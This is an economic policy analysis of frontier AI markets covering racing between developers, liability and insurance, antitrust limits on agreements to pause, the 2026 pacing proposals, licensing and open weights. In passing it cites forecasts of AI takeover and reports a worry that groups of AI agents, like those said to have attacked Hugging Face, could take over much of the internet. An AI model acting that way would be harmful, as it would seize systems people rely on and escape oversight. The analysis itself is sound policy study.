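The scheme has never faced a severe test. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident produced the most claims, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total payout at about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for an American accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, would be $47.8 billion.

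Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because it spares owners the cost of the worst accidents. Trout answers that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so victims would have more money available to them under a cap well above the company's worth, with compulsory insurance, than under unlimited liability with no insurance requirement. Reactor owners at least pay for the second layer of Price-Anderson cover themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) contrasts Price-Anderson with the federal programme that has backed terrorism insurance since the attacks of September 2001. It calls that programme "a straight subsidy" and links it to evidence of weaker precautions.

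Banks have a similar arrangement. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set out to recover about $16 billion from other banks, most of it from large ones.

Harms that exceed a firm's assets are therefore not new, but sharing the cost among firms works less well when there are few firms and the harms are larger. Ball imagines a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with the help of a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion. Three developers of that size could cover less than half of the damage even if they sold everything they owned.

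### Irreversible harm

Suppose releasing a model would earn 10 if it were safe and lose 60 if it weren't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now is worth 3 on average. Waiting a year to find out, and then releasing the model only if it is safe, is worth about 8.2 at a discount rate of 10%. If the developer could recall an unsafe model after losing 5, releasing now would be worth 8.5, which is more than waiting.

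Irreversibility is a reason for caution for a government as much as for a developer. It is not a market failure in itself, because a single developer that bore the whole loss would make these choices correctly. It does damage in a market when a rival would take the developer's customers during the year of waiting, or when others would bear most of the loss of 60.

Irreversibility also prevents learning. The nuclear industry reorganised its safety work after Three Mile Island, and bank regulators raised capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis, but after extinction nobody would be left to write new rules or collect compensation. Neither industry offers a precedent for that. The problem applies only to the worst AI disasters, since regulators would learn a good deal from, for example, a cyberattack that shut hospitals for a week.

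### Disagreement about the probability

Forecasters whom Gan cites put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, compared with the surveyed researchers' 5% to 10% and the 75% in his main case. These figures are answers to different questions, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

When developers disagree about a risk, those that underestimate it are more likely to release. Suppose five developers estimate a risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, the true figure is 5%, and each will release a model only if its own estimate is below 4%. Their average estimate is correct, but customers can buy only from the two that underestimated the risk. Trout calls this a winner's curse and expects the most successful developers to be among those that most underestimate the risk. He thinks compulsory insurance would help because developers would have to pay a premium before any accident,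 instead of relying on their own estimates.

An honest mistake about danger is not a market failure in the usual sense, because a developer that bore all the harm could make the same mistake. In that case, better research into the danger would do more good than making developers pay for the harm. But when competition favours the most optimistic developer, errors that would otherwise vary become a consistent bias towards underestimating the danger, which is closer to a market failure.

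Nuclear power has had this problem for decades. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the liability limit was a subsidy but did not try to measure it, because its size depended on disputed accident probabilities at each plant. The US Energy Information Administration later estimated the subsidy at about $30 million per reactor a year in 1991 dollars, according to Grist. Insurers now charge an average of $1.1 million a year for the first $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor. They can price smaller accidents, but most of the subsidy comes from the rare accidents that are hardest to price. Many banks made a comparable mistake before 2008 by trusting the top ratings that agencies had given to securities built from risky mortgages.

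In AI, the disagreement is also about which market failure is at work. When Gan removes the contest between developers first, it accounts for 69% of the gap if the risk at full speed is 25%, and 35% if the risk is 15%. Below about 12%, it accounts for none of the gap, because developers' impatience and the danger they don't count are enough to make them race as fast as he assumes they do.

### Losses that staying out doesn't prevent

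Tan's argument rests on this feature, which also has precedents. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why fishing boats deplete a sea they all depend on. A crew that stays in port saves few fish, because other crews catch them. In finance, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said in July 2007 that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to get up and dance. When credit markets froze the following year, cautious banks lost funding along with reckless ones.

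The Fukushima accident happened at one company's plant, but by May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. American utilities had faced the same danger after Three Mile Island, when another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. To police one another, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes how the institute once took warnings that a utility had ignored to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of its chief executive and chief operating officer.

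A shared loss led these companies to cooperate, likely because they served separate regions and had few customers to win from each other. Frontier developers also share a loss, but they compete for a prize, so their situation is closer to that of the fishing boats.

A shared loss can restrain firms even when there is a prize. In one outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms both pause when their AI is slightly ahead of safety knowledge but race when it is far ahead. Each further step adds less danger than the last, so firms have less reason to stop the further they have gone. Banks close to failure also tend to gamble because they have little left to lose.

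This evidence favours the view that AI combines known failures at an unusual scale. Tan identifies a limit to the standard remedy, but his result occurs when a shared loss is paired with a large prize for the winner, and he says it could also apply to autonomous weapons, weapons in space and synthetic biology. Only the possibility of a disaster that nobody survives lacks an economic precedent, and that would be as much a problem for a planned economy as for a market.

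### Power as a third harm

Suppose one developer sells AI to the whole world at marginal cost, plus a fixed fee that takes nearly all of the customers' gains. It also spends money on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. There would be no deadweight loss and no underprovision of safety, but one company would still decide who could use a technology that everyone relied on.

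Korinek and Vipra raise this concern about artificial general intelligence. They argue that if a model could do any mental work, the market for models would become the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would have unprecedented social and political power. Limiting concentration would then protect more than customers. OpenAI used such discretion on a small scale in 2023, when it gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley a head start over their competitors through early access to GPT-4. A company with far more capable models could give a political campaign or an army the same kind of advantage.

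Surplus calculations don't capture this because they don't account for who holds the money. When a monopolist in the numerical market takes 16 from its customers, total welfare is unchanged, even if the company spends the 16 on lobbying for rules that keep rivals out. Measures of safety don't capture it either. Using AI to seize power illegally would count as misuse, but a company can gain influence lawfully with a model that works perfectly and stays under control.

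The standard definition of a market failure relies on compensation, which also works badly here. If people had lost their say over the government, any payment they got would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power.

Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative. They also cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add only 0.07% a year to economic growth over a decade, in which case industry concentration would hardly matter. Spending on AI has since risen much faster than that estimate might suggest, though spending is not the same as economic growth. If AI does become that important, the harm could arise without any failure of pricing or safety, and a government monopoly would only move the power to the state. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging developers can sometimes make a race safer, but it would also leave fewer people in charge.

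### What turns on the label

A wrong diagnosis can lead to a remedy that barely works. Suppose a government decides that developers are careless and makes each of the three developers in Gan's model put 25% of its computing power into safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, because the developers take that computing power from serving customers and race harder. With the same share for safety and a common rule on capability research, the chance falls to 4%. If the problem were hidden information instead, testing and disclosure might be enough. If developers and regulators disagree about the danger, even a tax on harm may not produce the right choices.

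Whether underprovided safety is classed as a distinct market failure also affects what is legal. A competition authority might treat an agreement among three developers to slow their research as a cartel holding back a better product, while a safety regulator might consider it a sensible standard. American antitrust officials judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks his results support treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on price or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

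It is unclear who should weigh competition against safety. Competition authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have all published reports on the most general AI models, but Choi and colleagues say none has systematically examined how competition affects safety. They suggest the authorities may regard safety as outside their remit, or that governments may care more about lowering barriers so that their own companies can keep up. Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to consider safety, because measures that open up the market, such as releasing models for anyone to download, may conflict with safety rules.

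In the United States, different agencies regulate nuclear safety and utilities' market power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and enforces their insurance requirements, while other federal and state bodies oversee electricity rates and markets. Neither group is responsible for limiting utilities' political influence, which lobbying and election laws govern.

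## Policies for market power and safety, and where they conflict

A policy that lowers prices may push developers to race, and a safety rule may leave customers with fewer developers to choose from.

### Antitrust enforcement and access duties

Antitrust authorities can ask a court to break up a dominant firm or to change how it treats rivals. American courts have lately preferred to change firms' conduct. In September 2026 a judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Google must instead connect its advertising tools to an open standard, let website publishers export their data, and stop favouring its own tools in bidding. A monitor will check on Google for six years.

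A similar order against a model developer might require it to supply its models to rival coding tools on the same terms as to its own, and to let customers take their saved histories and settings elsewhere. Customers could then leave more easily, which should lower markups.

If the order brought in more developers, the racing models suggest that each would take more risk. But making it easier for customers to switch could reduce the incentive to release early. Choi and colleagues list switching costs, such as losing an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits, among the reasons an early release wins lasting business. In the earlier example with a 10% risk, both developers release untested models if the first mover keeps 70% of the later market, but both wait if it keeps 55%.

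A duty to supply also needs an exception for dangerous customers, or Anthropic could not restrict Mythos to organisations it has vetted. If the exception is too broad, a developer can call any refusal a safety measure. One possible test is whether the developer imposes the same restrictions on customers that don't compete with it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks rivalry can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This can only work for practices that recruits know about.

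### Mergers and limits on entry

Allowing mergers has roughly the opposite effects. If the two developers in the numerical market merged, the price would rise from 4.7 to 6 and customers' surplus would fall from 14.2 to 8. But in the racing models, firms put less of their effort into speed when they have fewer competitors. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as new capabilities.

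A government could also cap the merged company's price at about 2.7, just enough to cover its training costs. But if the government also wanted the safeguard that costs 1 per unit, each unit would cost 3 to supply, so the company would lose money on every sale. The price regulator therefore has to know what safety costs. It also has to check that the safeguards are in place, because a company that can't raise its price can still increase its profit by cutting safeguards that customers don't notice.

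### Agreements to slow down under American law

An agreement to slow down would keep several developers in the market and weaken their reason to race, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back a product.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn some, such as price-fixing and limits on output, without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output. Even if the court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

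The legal risk depends on what the developers promise one another.

| What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They share technical details of attacks and flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| They promise one another to pause | High |
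| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Very low |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if firms can see each other's progress. A real agreement would need inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month for six months, the loss would be $300 million and the developers would owe $900 million. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to join an agreement even if it would probably survive in court.

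Companies that cooperate already have some protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and a venture that has notified the government pays only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as only partial protection for a slowdown. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

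AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

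Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. One submission proposed a market-share threshold of 25% for research partnerships. This threshold wouldn't help the leading developers, since Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share alone at 55%.

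Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Elected officials would choose the threshold, and the law would protect developers from lawsuits better than guidance, which private plaintiffs can ignore.

### Agreements to slow down under EU law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists agreements to limit "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

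An agreement is allowed if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves some competition in place. In 1999 the Commission allowed an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, counting both the reduction in pollution and the savings on buyers' electricity bills. The decision is an encouraging precedent for counting benefits to people other than the buyers, but a pause in AI would differ from that agreement because it would hold back the best products.

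Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. They can seek informal guidance on new questions, but they can't apply for an exemption. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask" for the waiver that Amodei wants from the American government. An American waiver would not protect developers from European fines.

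### The pacing proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* was the title of an open letter published in July 2026. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adopted the phrase for a three-step plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

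OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported him the same day. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Public support for an idea doesn't prove an agreement to carry it out, and the consumers must also show that they were harmed. A judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

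The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and make a board committee responsible for enforcing repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. None of these commitments limits the speed of development.

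On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly developers could use AI to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic says no safety incident caused the delay, and that smaller experiments continue. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

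Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Models of racing between companies would predict this difference, because a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

Based on how fast the price of GPT-4-level models has fallen, if all progress stopped for 90 days, customers would be paying about 2.3 times as much at the end as they otherwise would have. After a 14-day stop, they would be paying about 14% more. The proposed wait should cost much less than this, because developers could still sell the new model in the meantime.

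A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". The leading companies would gain both from rules that made the race safer for everyone and from rules that kept smaller rivals out, so their support for a rule doesn't settle whether it is good.

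### Liability and insurance

If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, the expected cost becomes part of a model's price, and a developer with a safer model can charge less. Choi and colleagues' rule for a monopolist, which sets liability somewhat below the full harm, can also align the joint interests of two developers with society's. But each developer may still release too early to beat the other, so Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of releasing first.

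Insolvency weakens the incentive that liability gives developers to invest in safety, but compulsory insurance can restore some of it. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. Under liability alone, it would pay at most $0.5 billion a year for a safeguard that halves the risk. If the law required insurance for the full $300 billion, a fair premium would be $3 billion a year. The safeguard would cut the premium by $1.5 billion, so the developer would pay up to $1.5 billion a year for the safeguard.

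Insurance encourages developers to adopt a safeguard only if the insurer can check it. If insurers charged careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance would give developers less reason to be careful, because it would protect their assets. Insurers deal with this by inspecting their customers and making them bear part of any loss. Insurers also can't cover the largest harms. By most estimates, the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so no private policy could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

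In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes charging developers extra for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. Suppose a flaw caused $100 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $10 billion, so the court would charge $10.1 billion, which a company worth $100 billion could pay. Somebody would have to estimate that probability, which is difficult. The approach also offers little protection against a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

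The White House's Super Intelligence Task Force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, says that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products. Even if these laws apply to AI, they don't solve the insolvency problem. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would burden start-ups most, because a young company with a dangerous model might owe a premium larger than its revenue.

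### When a tax on harm fails

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that a standard tax on harm doesn't work when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Choi and colleagues explain that the tax fails because the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer 10, and an unsafe model would cause harm of 100. The regulator thinks there is a 15% chance that the model is unsafe, so it expects harm of 15 and opposes the release. The developer puts the chance at 2%. If it has to pay 100 when harm occurs, it expects to pay only 2, so it releases the model.

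A tax of 750 would make the developer expect to pay 15. But a developer that put the risk at 10% would expect to pay the same amount under a tax of only 150. The regulator doesn't know which estimate the developer holds, and the developer has a reason to misstate it. If the regulator charged everyone 750, it would stop the more cautious developer from releasing some models that the regulator thought were safe enough. Charging a fee in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would avoid this but ignore anything that only the developer knew.

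Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose regulating experiments in one stage and public release in another. In the example, the regulator could require a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the regulator's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe falls from 15% to 3.4%, and the developer's falls from 2% to 0.4%. They still disagree about the risk, but both now favour release, because even the regulator expects a harm of only 3.4. If the model fails, both know it is unsafe. The policy depends on a good test and on keeping the experiment itself from doing serious harm.

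### Licensing and audits

Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test frontier models, and he wants the regulator to be able to block dangerous ones. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls this "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicts that models would queue for approval while China's developers faced no such delay (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

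That accusation has some economic basis, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In the numerical example, two developers each earn 2.1 after training costs. If a licence costs each of them 3, both lose money, so one eventually leaves and the other charges the monopoly price.

Illinois SB 315 limits this problem with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year.

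| Annual revenue | Compliance cost with no threshold | Compliance cost with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | None |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The revenue threshold protects new developers, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would be exempt, although its model could be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

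The amount of computation used in training is a closer measure of capability. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, Sacks says Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. He objects that this would cover small companies, including some that only adapt an open-weight model. Applying the rules only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold would address much of his objection, but would exempt some powerful models.

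The EU AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Neither group needs a licence before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so large companies can be fined more, but much of the paperwork doesn't increase with company size.

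Customers can also learn from audits which models are safe, as long as the auditors are honest. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid the auditors from a central fund. The auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the factories polluted less.

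### Open weights

Open release keeps a model's price near its running cost, but the developer can't withdraw the model from criminals or stop them from removing its safeguards.

Suppose a monopolist releases its model openly and the price falls from 6 to 2. Customers and sellers together gain 8 a year, or 40 over five years. If criminals discover a dangerous use, it causes harm of 20 a year. A closed developer can block that use after a month, but with an open model the harm continues for all five years, which adds about 98 to the total. Open release is therefore better on average if the chance that criminals discover such a use is below 41%.

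Selling the model as a closed product for a year may be better still. If that year reveals whether the danger exists, the developer can then release the model openly only if it is safe. Waiting gives up 8 units of benefit, but releasing immediately is better only if the risk is below about 12%. A government could therefore encourage developers to delay open release without banning it, although a year may not be long enough to discover every danger.

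Open release also depends on somebody's willingness to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra attribute Meta's early open models partly to its advertising business, which didn't depend on selling access to AI, and partly to its late start. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu et al., 2025) shows how government rules forcing developers to be more open can backfire. In its model, openness helps a new developer learn from an established one, while use of the established developer's model makes later adaptation cheaper for customers. The established developer weighs both effects when choosing how open to be. If a rule takes that choice away, the developer may invest less, and everyone can end up worse off.

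### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed developer that puts safety before speed can make the race safer and encourage private rivals to be more careful. In the simple race described earlier, three private firms each put 25% of their resources into speed, and the chance of catastrophe is also 25%. If a public developer that puts 10% into speed replaces one of them, the other two reduce their share to about 24%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 22%.

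If the public developer joins the three private firms instead, the chance falls only to about 23%, and the private firms go very slightly faster because each is less likely to win. In this example, it is safer to turn an existing developer into a public one than to add a new public developer.

A public developer could also lower prices by selling access at marginal cost, with taxpayers covering the cost of training. But if its model were as good as the private ones, private developers might no longer recover their training costs. If the public developer's model were a year behind because of its caution, the model would compete mainly with open-weight models and do little to lower prices at the frontier. A public developer would also give the government more control over AI.

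### How the policies compare

| Policy | Price | Innovation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust enforcement and access duties | Lower | Helps firms that build on models; may weaken the reward for training | Worse if more developers race; better if easier switching reduces the first mover's advantage |
| Mergers or limits on entry | Higher | Less pressure to improve, but less duplicated research | Less racing; more damage if everyone relies on one model |
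| Agreement or law to slow down | Falls more slowly | Slower at the frontier; more time for safety research | Better if all leading developers comply |
| Liability and insurance | Higher, to cover expected harm | Favours safer designs; burdens start-ups | Better for harms that developers or insurers can pay for |
| Tax on harm | Higher | Discourages harmful uses | Unreliable if developer and regulator disagree about the risk |
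| Testing first, then a decision on release | Slightly higher | Some delay | Better if the tests are good |
| Licensing and audits | Higher if small developers leave | Slower; thresholds protect new developers | Better if auditors are independent |
| Open weights | Much lower | Easier to build on models; less revenue for training | Worse for misuse that nobody can reverse |
| Cautious public developer | Lower if it sells a competitive model at cost | Depends on whether private developers stay | Better, especially if it replaces a private developer |
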